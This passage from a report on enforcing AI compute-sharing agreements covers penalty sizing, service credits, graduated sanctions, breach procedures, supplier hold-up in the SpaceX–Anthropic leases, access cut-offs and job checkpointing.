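| 3 | 0.9 | $120 million | $133 million |
| 1 | 0.6 | $40 million | $67 million |
| 1 | 0.9 | $40 million | $44 million |

The required penalty falls in proportion to the time it takes to detect a breach, so better meters can replace larger penalties. Lost future business also counts toward the penalty. If the customer would cancel a renewal worth $70 million in profit to the landlord, the contract itself only needs to set a penalty of a little over $130 million.

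In Becker's model, if only the product of p and f matters, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines on those who are caught, because detection costs money and fines don't. But Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are severe. An arbitrator who would readily find a breach worth $50 million might want far stronger evidence before ordering a payment of $800 million. That would lower the chance of proving a breach, which would raise the required payment again. Becker also cites estimates for seven serious crimes in which the number of offences usually responded more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. Companies may behave differently, but this is another reason to spend money on detection first.

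### Limits set by courts and solvency

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award damages above the victim's loss if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The landlord has such a chance. But American courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract, and both English and American courts can refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of proportion to the harm or interest it protects. If the customer lost $120 million, the extra $80 million is the part a court is most likely to refuse to enforce. The parties can make enforcement more likely by recording, when they sign, the losses that would be hard to prove later, such as those from a delayed product launch.

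The landlord's wealth is a harder limit on penalties. If the landlord has only $100 million to lose, a 60% chance of losing it all costs it $60 million on average, which is what it gains from six weeks of withholding. Raising the contract penalty above $100 million won't deter a longer breach. The customer then needs faster detection or a guarantee from somebody richer, such as a parent company or a bank.

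Smaller penalties can sometimes be enough. *Deterrence and Damages*, a law review article, argues that dividing the harm by the probability of punishment is almost never necessary for the best level of deterrence, and that the alternatives often cost the offender much less. One reason a smaller penalty can work is that larger breaches are easier to prove. Suppose the landlord can gain $60 million from a breach that the customer has a 30% chance of proving, or $120 million from one that the customer has a 60% chance of proving. If the landlord must pay 1.2 times its gain when a breach is proved, it earns $38.4 million on average from the smaller breach and $33.6 million from the larger one. It has no reason to expand the breach, although it still profits from the smaller one.

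A lease can also penalize shortfalls and deliberate diversion separately. The customer may be able to prove a shortfall from its meters much more reliably than anyone can prove that the landlord caused it on purpose. Suppose the landlord owes the $120 million for any unexcused shortfall, which the customer can prove 90% of the time, plus a surcharge for deliberate diversion, which it can prove 60% of the time. The first payment costs the landlord $108 million on average. The surcharge has to cover the remaining $12 million on average, so it must exceed $20 million. The total penalty needed falls from $200 million to $140 million.

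### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Who triggers it | Who bears the cost of punishing | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service credits | The customer, by filing a claim | The customer, who has to collect the evidence | They cover few kinds of failure and pay little |
| Liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance | The injured party, with a court's help if necessary | The injured party, until it recovers its legal costs | A court rejects the sum, or the debtor can't pay |
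| Deposit held by a third party | An expert or auditor whose decision releases the money | Whoever's capital is locked up | The deposit is too small, or a lawsuit freezes it |
| Take-or-pay | The supplier, by sending an invoice | The supplier, if it has to sue | It protects only the supplier, and fails if the customer is insolvent |
| Reciprocal dependence | Either party, by holding back what it supplies | Both parties | One dispute spreads to the rest of their business |
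| Loss of future allocation | The pool's administrator | Almost nobody, if others can use the chips | It has no force near the end of the agreement or against the controller |
| Forfeited stakes | Software, after a failed check | The network, which pays for the checks | The check is wrong, or the stake has lost its value |

Becker points out that a fine costs society almost nothing apart from collection, because others receive what the offender pays, whereas imprisonment costs others as well as the offender. Penalties in a compute agreement differ in the same way. If an operator suspends a team with 250 chips for a 30-day month and leaves the chips idle, the pool loses 180,000 chip-hours. The operator can avoid this loss by instead deducting the same amount from the team's later allocation and giving it to others.

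Liquidated damages spare the customer from proving how much it lost. They are most useful when the customer can subtract them from its next payment, because the supplier then has to sue if it disagrees. But CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), for example, forbid the cloud company's customers to withhold or offset any amount they owe.

A deposit solves the collection problem but is expensive. If capital costs 8% a year, locking up $200 million costs $16 million a year. A bank guarantee, in which the bank promises to pay when the named expert certifies a breach, would cost $3 million at an assumed fee of 1.5%. However, the bank will offer one only to a supplier it expects can repay it.

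Take-or-pay makes it costly for a customer to abandon its commitment, so a supplier can borrow against the contract to build. It protects a customer that receives less compute than it contracted for only if the minimum payment falls when delivery falls short. A customer that owes $100 million a month and receives 92% of its chip-hours should owe at most $92 million.

Reciprocal dependence can discourage a breach without a court's involvement. One form is a supplier owning shares in its customer, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. If a supplier with a 10% stake breaches the agreement and reduces the customer's value by $100 million, its stake loses $10 million. This is a weak deterrent on its own, because the supplier keeps the whole gain from diverting the chips.

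Some decentralised compute networks, which rent out chips belonging to many independent owners, make each owner deposit digital tokens. If a machine fails a check, software automatically takes part of the deposit. Nobody has to decide to punish, so the threat is credible even when punishment would be awkward. But the software can't distinguish sabotage from a power cut unless somebody has given it a way to. The tokens can also lose value when the network is in trouble. After a 60% fall, an owner who deposited tokens worth $10,000 has only $4,000 at stake, though the temptation to cheat may not have changed.

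### What cloud service credits pay

Service credits are the standard remedy in public cloud contracts. Under AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022), a customer that runs machines in at least two of a region's data-centre zones can claim a credit of 10% of its monthly bill for those machines if they are available less than 99.99% of the time. The credit rises to 30% below 99% and to 100% below 95%. For a single machine, credits start below 99.5%.

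Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) divides the 20 October 2025 outage in AWS's largest region into a core failure of 2 hours and 36 minutes and a further 7.5 hours in which customers had trouble starting new machines. October has 744 hours, so a customer that lost its connection for the whole core failure still had 99.65% availability. That customer would get a 10% credit under the regional terms. A customer with a single machine would get no credit, although AWS also waives the charge for any hour in which a machine is down for more than six minutes.

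Most customers probably received no credits for the second phase. A machine counts as unavailable only if it has no external connection, and customers whose existing machines stayed online were only unable to add more. AWS may grant credits for other problems at its discretion.

Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month for its machines and loses $50,000 in profit for each hour offline. The core failure costs it $130,000, and its $10,000 credit covers about 8% of that. Parametrix put the losses of US companies at $500–650 million. Credits of 10% would match that only if the affected customers' bills for the month totaled $5–6.5 billion. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has a commercial interest in large estimates. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* reports a much wider preliminary range of $38–581 million from the risk analysts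 at CyberCube. At the bottom of that range, credits might have covered a substantial part of the losses.

Insurance fills little of the gap. Most cyber policies start to pay only after 8 to 12 hours, according to Parametrix, and the core failure was over long before that. Paying the customer also doesn't deter the supplier unless the supplier's own premium rises. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that smaller companies have little power to negotiate better terms with a dominant provider.

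Specialist AI clouds use similar terms. CoreWeave caps credits at half the month's charge. The customer must request a credit within ten days and send logs showing the lost connection. CoreWeave decides any dispute in good faith from its own records, which the customer may audit. Nvidia uses a better measure for its DGX Cloud service, dividing the system hours it delivered by the hours it committed, so missing capacity counts even if everything else is online. But the credit applies only to a future order, so a customer that leaves because of poor service can't use it.

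At both AWS and CoreWeave, a service credit is normally the customer's only remedy for poor availability. The credit can be larger than what a landlord would gain by under-delivering. On a bill of $1.25 billion a month, a 10% credit would be $125 million, more than three times the gain from a 3% shortfall. But a cluster that runs slowly while staying connected counts as fully available, so it doesn't trigger the credit. A large customer should therefore tie the credit to the speed of its reference workload and to delivered chip-hours.

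### Monitoring and graduated sanctions in the field

Under Becker's formula, the penalty must exceed the gain from a breach, but many communities that successfully share a resource start with much smaller penalties. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared long-lasting arrangements for sharing pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals with others that had failed. The successful ones tended to have monitors who were users themselves or answered to users, and graduated sanctions, which start small and increase for serious or repeated breaches.

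Many of these communities made monitoring easy or rewarding. On Spanish canals where farmers took water in turn, the farmer next in line had a strong reason to watch the farmer whose turn it was. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 limited each household to as many cows on the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter, and the official who fined violators kept half the money. Operators of a shared cluster can copy the Spanish arrangement by showing each team whose job is delaying its own. Copying Törbel's is riskier, because an auditor who keeps part of each penalty has a reason to report breaches that didn't happen.

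The fines on the Spanish canals were low compared with the value of the water. They could still work because guards and neighbours often caught offenders, who had to go on living among them. A small fine also reassures everyone else that the monitors are watching, so they don't feel foolish for keeping the rules.

Breaches sometimes showed that a rule was wrong. Ostrom retells how guards in a Japanese village caught respected villagers cutting poles in the common forest before the official opening day. The villagers needed the poles at once for their vegetable crops, and the headman had set the date too late. The village settled the matter with a donation to its school.

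Ostrom's cases were mostly small communities whose members expected their children to use the same resource. Few cloud contracts involve a group like that. A university cluster or a company's research teams are more similar, though people there still change jobs.

Few organisations that share AI resources have adopted graduated sanctions. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses a four-point scale to score institutions that share data, compute, models, knowledge or energy against each of Ostrom's eight design principles. He finds that graduated sanctions are among the least developed elements, along with the governance of energy. Monitoring is strong for compute, because compute is easy to measure. Groups that train a model together while each member keeps its own data have only one sanction available, which is to expel a member. He calls the scores "a map,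 not a measurement", since they rest on his own reading of published work.

Expulsion as the only sanction is a problem because the other members will hesitate to use it for a small breach, and small breaches then go unpunished. A research pool could instead use these steps:

1. For a first overuse, the team repays the excess chip-hours from its next allocation.
2. For a second within a year, it repays three times the excess.
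3. For a third, it also loses a quarter of its next quarterly allocation, and somebody outside the team has to approve its large jobs.
4. For a fourth, the pool suspends the team for a quarter and gives its chips to others.

Suppose a team takes 10,000 extra chip-hours and has an even chance of getting caught. Under the first penalty step, it repays 5,000 hours on average and gains 5,000. Under the second, it repays 15,000 on average and loses 5,000. Because the first step is lenient toward honest mistakes, a team that breaks the rules deliberately can expect to gain from one breach. The pool can limit that gain by reserving the first step for small excesses.

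The steps need changes if AI agents submit the jobs. Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation* that many agents don't remember earlier penalties. A warning therefore teaches them nothing, and the system has to restrict their access directly. Johnson's design for a shared knowledge base also distinguishes agents that malfunction from those that act in bad faith. However, the simulation of 100 agents never used the sanctions, so they remain untested.

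### Whether most breaches are deliberate

Penalties are the wrong response if most parties want to comply. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually intend to keep their treaties. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity to comply, and the time it takes for conditions to change. They thought formal sanctions were costly and rarely effective, and recommended openness, help for parties in difficulty, and talks about what the treaty means.

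Both main problems, ambiguous terms and inability to deliver, are common in compute agreements. OpenAI's 20% pledge was ambiguous, and Arcee's partner could not finish its data centre on time. A penalty would not have got the data centre finished sooner, and a large one could have bankrupted the partner.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply so often because most treaties require little of them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Members have more to gain by cheating on a deep agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement. High compliance with many shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how well states would comply with a deep one that had no penalties.

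A promise to share compute can go from shallow to deep if demand for chips rises. A company that lends 1,000 chips nobody else wants gives up almost nothing. If a shortage later lets it rent out each chip for $3 an hour, keeping the promise costs it about $2.2 million in lost rent over a 30-day month.

The two explanations also predict different patterns. Breaches caused by temptation should cluster when chips are scarce and continue after the parties clarify the wording, whereas breaches caused by ambiguity should occur regardless of chip supply and stop after the clarification. Incapacity is harder to distinguish from temptation, because data centres also tend to run late when everybody is trying to buy the same equipment.

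Most large compute agreements signed during the current shortage are deep in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, meaning that they require parties to act very differently from how they would without an agreement, so they need penalties. But Chayes and Chayes are right that the response to a suspected breach should start with consultation, because a party can't reliably tell on the first day whether it faces a misunderstanding, a fault or a theft.

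### A procedure for a suspected breach

The parties should agree on the procedure before they need it. In a commercial lease it could run as follows:

1. The customer gives notice within five days of an alarm and lists the chips, dates and readings that concern it.
2. Both sides preserve their logs and exchange them within another five days. If one side withholds a log, the expert may assume that it supports the other side.
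3. The supplier has ten days to restore the missing capacity. The price falls from the first day of the shortfall, whatever the cause.
4. If they still disagree, an engineer whom both sides chose when they signed decides within 20 days how much the supplier delivered, whether an exception applies and, if the logs allow it, what caused the shortfall.
5. Throughout, the supplier keeps supplying and the customer keeps paying. The disputed part of each payment goes into an account that neither side controls.
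6. The supplier pays the sum that the contract sets for that size and number of breaches.
7. If the obligation itself has become unworkable, the parties renegotiate it.

The steps up to the expert's decision can take 40 days. In the earlier example, the landlord would gain another $53 million if it kept diverting chips for that long. The sum it owes therefore has to keep growing until it restores the supply, or it will take all the time each deadline allows.

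An expert can settle a technical question faster than a court, but the expert's decision binds the parties only through their contract. If the sums are large, the parties should allow an appeal to arbitration, because courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award. The loser should have to pay the disputed amount into the neutral account before appealing.

The procedure also has to cover suspected breaches by the customer. A team that was promised 250 chips and runs jobs on 400 can lose the extra 150 at once but keep its 250 until someone has heard its explanation. Standard terms are often much harsher. CoreWeave may suspend a customer's reserved capacity as soon as it discovers a material violation, without giving the customer time to fix it, whereas a customer with a complaint has to file a claim and wait up to 60 days for a credit.

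A supplier sometimes has to interrupt service before an expert can review the reason. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta allows CoreWeave to limit access temporarily, at its sole discretion and without liability, for emergency maintenance, for network security or on a government's order. If a government orders the limit, CoreWeave must warn Meta as early as the law allows so that Meta can challenge the order. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for an expert to review each emergency afterwards, so that the supplier can't use the exception to divert chips.

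### Retaliation after a false alarm

Even good monitoring sometimes produces false alarms, and the response to one can do more harm than the supposed breach. Take the two companies from the earlier game, which each earn $10 million a month when both comply. Suppose that in any month each has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the other cheated. If one false alarm is enough for either company to end the agreement for good, the agreement has a 38% chance of collapsing within a year, although nobody has broken it, and only about a 9% chance of lasting five years.

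Repaying each breach with one month of overuse can start a feud, even though it seems milder. If A wrongly accuses B and overuses the cluster in response, B retaliates for this real breach the next month, and A retaliates the month after. Each new error can end the feud or make it worse. Over a long period, both companies comply in about a quarter of months, both overuse in another quarter, and only one complies in the remaining half. Each earns an average of (10 + 14 + 4 + 6)/4 = $8.5 million a month.

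If each company instead randomly forgives one in five apparent breaches, feuds end much sooner and the average rises to about $9.85 million. Cheating is still unprofitable, because a company that overuses the cluster for one month gains at most $4 million, while the higher risk of retaliation costs it about $4.1 million at the earlier discount factor of 0.9. If the companies forgave half of all apparent breaches, that risk would cost a cheat only about $2.6 million, and both would go back to overusing the cluster.

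A contract can require a second, independent test before anyone retaliates, so it doesn't need to forgive suspected breaches at random. If an honest supplier has a 2% chance of failing each test, it has only a 0.04% chance of failing both. To keep the tests independent, the second should use different chips or a different method.

Waiting for confirmation also raises the payment needed to deter a breach. If it adds a month to the landlord's three months of undetected withholding, the payment rises from $200 million to about $267 million. A second test that takes three days would add less than $7 million.

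## Limiting a supplier's power to cut access

Every penalty in the previous section applies only if there is a breach. A supplier that gives 90 days' notice under a contract that permits it commits no breach and owes nothing, even if its customer needs more than a year to replace the chips. Once a customer has built its products around a cluster, the supplier can also threaten to withdraw and then offer to stay for a higher price, which economists call hold-up.

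### How hold-up works

Suppose a company rents 100 units of compute for $100 million a month and earns $160 million a month from them, for a profit of $60 million a month. The supplier can end the contract on three months' notice, but the company would need 15 months to replace the compute. If the supplier gave notice today, the company would go without the compute for 12 months and lose $720 million in profit.

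Suppose rents have risen and the supplier could get $110 million a month from another customer. For those 12 months, it would refuse any offer below $110 million, while the current customer would pay up to $160 million. If they settle halfway, the rent becomes $135 million a month. The first $10 million of the increase matches the rise in market rents. The customer pays the other $25 million a month, or $300 million over the year, because it has no alternative.

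Before it signed, the same company could have made several suppliers compete for its business, but it lost that advantage once it moved its work to one of them. The threat to cut access also works only if the supplier can find another customer quickly. If the chips would sit idle for six months, the supplier would collect $660 million over the year by cutting access and $1.2 billion by keeping the customer at the old price, so the customer has little reason to believe the threat.

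Hold-up does some of its damage before anyone makes a threat, because a customer that fears it will avoid tuning its software to one supplier's chips, even where that tuning would save both sides money.

### The SpaceX–Anthropic agreements

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. The announcement gave no price, length or exit terms, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a newsletter comparing the two companies' filings. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, then wrote in a reply on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took "actions that harm humanity". The press release did not mention such a right, and it was unclear whether the contract did, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*.

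Two weeks later SpaceX published its share prospectus. According to the passage that Willison excerpts, the rent is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party can leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its headline figure on the full three years. On 28 May Musk posted that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". CNA reported that he described a 180-day lease, followed by a mutual 90-day cancellation right. He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, though it would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

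Musk's post and SpaceX's filing differ less than they seem to. Malik (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* that SpaceX amended its prospectus on 1 June to say that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Adding the 90-day notice period gives a minimum term of about six months, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* also reports. Six months at the full rate is $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure. Read literally, Musk's post would allow notice only after the first 180 days, so the earliest exit would be at about nine months. The filing is better evidence because a company is liable to investors for false statements in its prospectus.

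The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements themselves. In a reply quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX argued that its business did not substantially depend on the agreements, because either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX was justifying keeping the contracts private, but its reply also gave Anthropic written evidence that a threat by SpaceX to leave would be credible.

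In July Musk promised on X never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is 'Clear AI Leader'*. Breaking the promise might damage his reputation somewhat, but the promise, like OpenAI's 20% pledge, leaves a key term undefined, in this case "badly".

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October describes a much larger arrangement. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under two agreements with terms extending into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The non-cancellable period ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. After that, either party can leave either agreement on 90 days' notice. Depending on the day each period ends, the earliest end date is between 1 April and 1 May 2027 for the first agreement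 and between 30 May and 29 June for the second. Even if Anthropic paid the full combined rate from December through June, it would spend $21.7 billion, or 18% of the maximum.

Anthropic kept these terms in the amended prospectus it filed on 10 November. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated on X the next day, the contract would not run beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. No one had reported a cancellation notice when Infobae described the exchange. At a conference on 18 November, Musk said Anthropic had told him it was "extremely likely" to keep renting and would probably want another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic has announced no such deal, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

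### Which side could hold up the other

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November that SpaceX could use the notice clause to reoffer the contract at two to three times the price, and that Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause "works both ways", because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful. Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it* reports both arguments.

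Anthropic's revenue suggests a limit on how much SpaceX could charge it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, according to Tom's Hardware. If compute prices doubled, each dollar spent would bring in $1.04, and if they tripled, only 69 cents. Anthropic might pay such prices for a while to finish training a model or keep its customers, and an average is a poor guide to the value of its most valuable jobs. But a lasting tripling looks implausible, and even a 50% increase would cost Anthropic about $18.6 billion a year.

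Musk's point about a glut is also correct, though limited. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic. If chips became cheap, Anthropic could threaten to leave and ask for a discount.

In late 2026, though, SpaceX had the stronger bargaining position. Its finance chief said that new deployments were paying for themselves in less than a year at current prices, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. A supplier that recovers its money that fast has less to fear from a customer leaving in the second year. On the same earnings call, Musk said SpaceX could rent out its compute "several times over" and that its short contracts were renewing at higher prices. SpaceX had an incentive to make such claims, but Musk also said it had tried to rent capacity elsewhere for its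 own work and found none, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Anthropic would have to look for replacement capacity in the same market.

### Working out the exposure

A customer can estimate its exposure from three numbers: the share s of its compute that one supplier provides, the months R it needs to replace that compute, and the months of notice N. If R is longer than N, its exposure is:

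E = s × (R − N)

E is the lost capacity, measured in months of the customer's whole supply.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If SpaceX cut access with three months' notice, Anthropic would therefore wait 9 to 15 months for replacement capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals total roughly $103 billion a year. SpaceX's deal, at its full rate, is 36% of that, so Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 months of everything the five deals provide. SpaceX's share of the chips may be smaller than its share of the dollars, because short-term compute typically costs more per unit.

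Anthropic already has some replacement capacity on order. AMD has agreed to supply a first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, and about 401 megawatts from the data-centre company TeraWulf should follow from late 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Anthropic could move the work it runs on SpaceX's compute there, but it would give up planned growth. Waiting for a new building instead could leave a much longer gap. Musk claims that SpaceX can bring a data centre online in eight or nine months, against two and a half years for competitors. On his figures, a customer waiting for a competitor's building would have a gap of 27 months.

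The next table uses the earlier example of a company that rents 100 units, needs 15 months to replace them and makes $0.6 million a month from each. A unit-month is one unit for one month. The extra costs are assumptions, and a real supplier might quote very different ones.

| Arrangement | Unit-months lost if one supplier leaves | Profit lost | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, 3 months' notice | 1,200 | $720 million | None |
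| Two equal suppliers, 3 months' notice | 600 | $360 million | $60 million (rents 5% higher) |
| One supplier, 12 months' notice | 300 | $180 million | $96 million (rent 8% higher) |
| Four contracts with staggered expiry | 750 | $450 million | $24 million (rent 2% higher) |
| 20 spare units elsewhere | 960 | $576 million | $240 million |

In the fourth case, the supplier can give notice on only one 25-unit contract each quarter. The customer orders replacements for all four contracts as soon as the first notice arrives, so the gaps last 12, 9, 6 and 3 months.

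These protections are worth buying only if the supplier is likely enough to leave. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg that there was an 80% chance the SpaceX–Anthropic deal would still exist in two years. That implies about a 10% chance each year that it ends, although his estimate is only a guess. At those odds, extending notice to 12 months saves $54 million a year on average and costs $96 million, so the longer notice is worth at most 4.5% extra rent. The spare units save only about $14 million, so they make sense only if they also do useful work, such as research that the customer can stop at any time.

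In this example, a second supplier saves the customer nothing on average, because twice as many suppliers might leave and each departure costs half as much. It still halves the worst loss, which matters to a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $720 million.

These averages leave out hold-up, which is a larger reason to pay for notice. Suppose a shortage lets the supplier reopen the price one year in three. It can charge the extra $25 million a month for 12 months if it must give three months' notice, but for only three months if it must give 12. The longer notice therefore saves another $75 million a year on average, bringing the total saving to $129 million a year, which now exceeds the cost of the longer notice.

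A right to stay can be cheaper than any of these. The contract could let the customer stay for up to 12 months after the notice expires, at a market rent taken from an index the parties chose at signing. The customer would pay $110 million instead of $135 million. The supplier would earn what another tenant would have paid, but it would lose the option of using the chips itself. SpaceX has said it wants to keep that option, so it would presumably ask a high price to give it up.

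Google negotiated some protection of a different kind in its own lease from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors report that neither side can cancel until after 31 December 2026. If SpaceX delivered the roughly 110,000 GPUs more than a month late, Google could end the lease or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. These late-delivery terms do not protect Google if SpaceX ends the lease early.

### Other cut-offs

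The customer had the least at stake when OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would wind down the contract and proposed 12 November, 76 days later, as the last day. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it gave the maximum notice in the contract. It says it is ending the contract because, given its experience of Musk's companies, it "cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service".

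The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control (a change in who owns the customer), Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*. Users could still connect to supported OpenAI models with their own accounts. But Cursor would lose contractual access to future models such as Astra, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

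OpenAI also had a commercial motive. It sells a rival coding tool, Codex, and SpaceX bought Cursor partly to compete with it, according to Fortune (2026). Either motive or both could explain the decision, so a customer can't rely on a supplier's stated reason to tell whether a withdrawal was about safety.

Anthropic, the dependent party in the SpaceX leases, has also withdrawn access as a supplier. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Windsurf's chief executive said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all its direct access to the Claude 3 models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned the shortage of compute.

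In the third case, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 after an order from the US government. Hindustan Times describes the suspension, which lasted several weeks, as abrupt. Anthropic restored access in early July after reworking the models' safeguards and, by its own account, working more closely with the government on pre-release testing.

| Cut-off | Notice | Stated reason | Work affected |
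|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | 76 days | Doubt that SpaceX would keep to the terms of service | About 5% of Cursor's user traffic |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | Under five days, according to Windsurf | Reluctance to supply a rival; scarce compute | Nearly all direct access to Claude 3 models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Abrupt | US government order | All use of the two models, for several weeks |

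The share of work affected matters as much as the notice. Most Cursor users could pick another model from a menu on the same day, so R was close to zero for them and even short notice would have done limited damage. A customer that rents a whole cluster may have no other cluster to move to. Still, the Cursor case shows that a customer can lose its supplier because of its own shareholders' actions. A start-up that hopes to sell itself should ask for the change-of-control clause to require a minimum period of continued supply.

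### What a contract cannot bind

A supplier can promise not to withdraw access for its own reasons, but it must still obey the law. A government can therefore also cut off access, for example by requiring an export licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would get licences. Nvidia's contracts with its customers had no influence on either decision.

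Since the remote-access rules of November 2026, licences also affect rented chips, so a customer in a restricted country may lose access to a machine it never imported.

A government can restrict a customer in a third country through the customer's supplier. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

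A second supplier adds no protection against a US government order if both suppliers need a US licence, because one order can close both, even if they are in different cities. A customer outside the United States that wants protection has to keep some capacity that doesn't depend on a US licence, and that capacity may be slower or more expensive. Full independence is rarely available at any price, because nearly all the leading chips contain American designs or technology.

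If a government orders a supplier to suspend access, the contract can still decide who bears the loss. It can require the supplier to refund prepaid rent, stop take-or-pay charges during the suspension, apply for a licence and keep the customer's data retrievable where the order permits. It should also allow the supplier to restrict access only as far as the order requires. Otherwise a supplier that has to block one customer's training jobs might use the order as a reason to reclaim the whole cluster.

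### An upstream state and a treaty

States that share compute under a treaty would have no national court above them, and the 2025 dispute over the Indus rivers shows what arbitration can do without one. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped to negotiate, gives Pakistan most of the water from three western rivers that reach it through territory India controls. The treaty provides for neutral experts and a court of arbitration to settle disputes. It has no provision for one country to suspend it unilaterally, and it remains in force until both governments ratify a replacement or an agreement to end it.

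On 23 April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denies such support. A court of arbitration ruled in June that it could still hear the existing case despite India's decision, and in August it held that India must in general let the western rivers flow to Pakistan. India rejected both rulings and said it had never recognised the court. The arbitrators could rule on what the treaty required but could not make India comply.

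In the Indus waters dispute, India's limited reservoir capacity protected Pakistan more than the legal rulings did. India could not hold back most of the water, and building more storage would take years. It could still change the timing of flows or stop sharing flood and river data. A state that hosts another state's chips has no such physical limit and could disconnect them within hours. A compute treaty would therefore protect its parties more by keeping each party's chips on its own territory than by setting up a better court.

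### Making it easier to leave

A customer can shorten R by making its work portable. It can keep copies of its data and models outside the supplier's buildings, avoid software that runs on only one cloud, and practise moving before it has to. Running 5% of the work at a second supplier in a yearly trial would reveal most of the hidden dependencies. Portable code loses some speed, because code that runs on every chip is rarely the fastest on any of them. If portable code needs 4% more compute, the company in the example pays an extra $48 million a year. Shortening R from 15 months to 12 would not save that much through avoided withdrawals alone.

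For shared machines that owners may take back at any moment, the basic tool is a checkpoint, a saved copy of a job from which it can restart. Frequent saving wastes time, while infrequent saving risks losing more work. If a save takes δ minutes and interruptions arrive M minutes apart on average, the best interval between saves is approximately:

τ = √(2δM)

If each save takes five minutes and there is one interruption a day, τ, the best interval between saves, is √(2 × 5 × 1,440), or 120 minutes. Saving then takes about 4% of the time and repeating lost work another 4%. If interruptions come every six hours, the best interval falls to an hour and the total loss rises to about 17%. These figures exclude restart time.

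Under GPUnion, a system that researchers described in 2025 for sharing GPUs on a university campus, each laboratory lends its servers voluntarily and can withdraw them at any time. Jobs run in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. The system saves jobs automatically and moves them to another machine when an owner withdraws. In campus case studies, it successfully moved 94% of workloads after withdrawals, and the number of interactive sessions rose by 40%.

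This works well for a pool of small jobs, and it reverses the usual approach because the owners don't have to commit to staying. It depends on finding a free machine elsewhere on campus. A training run on 100,000 chips can save its state just as well, but it can't resume until another 100,000 are available.

#### The EU Data Act

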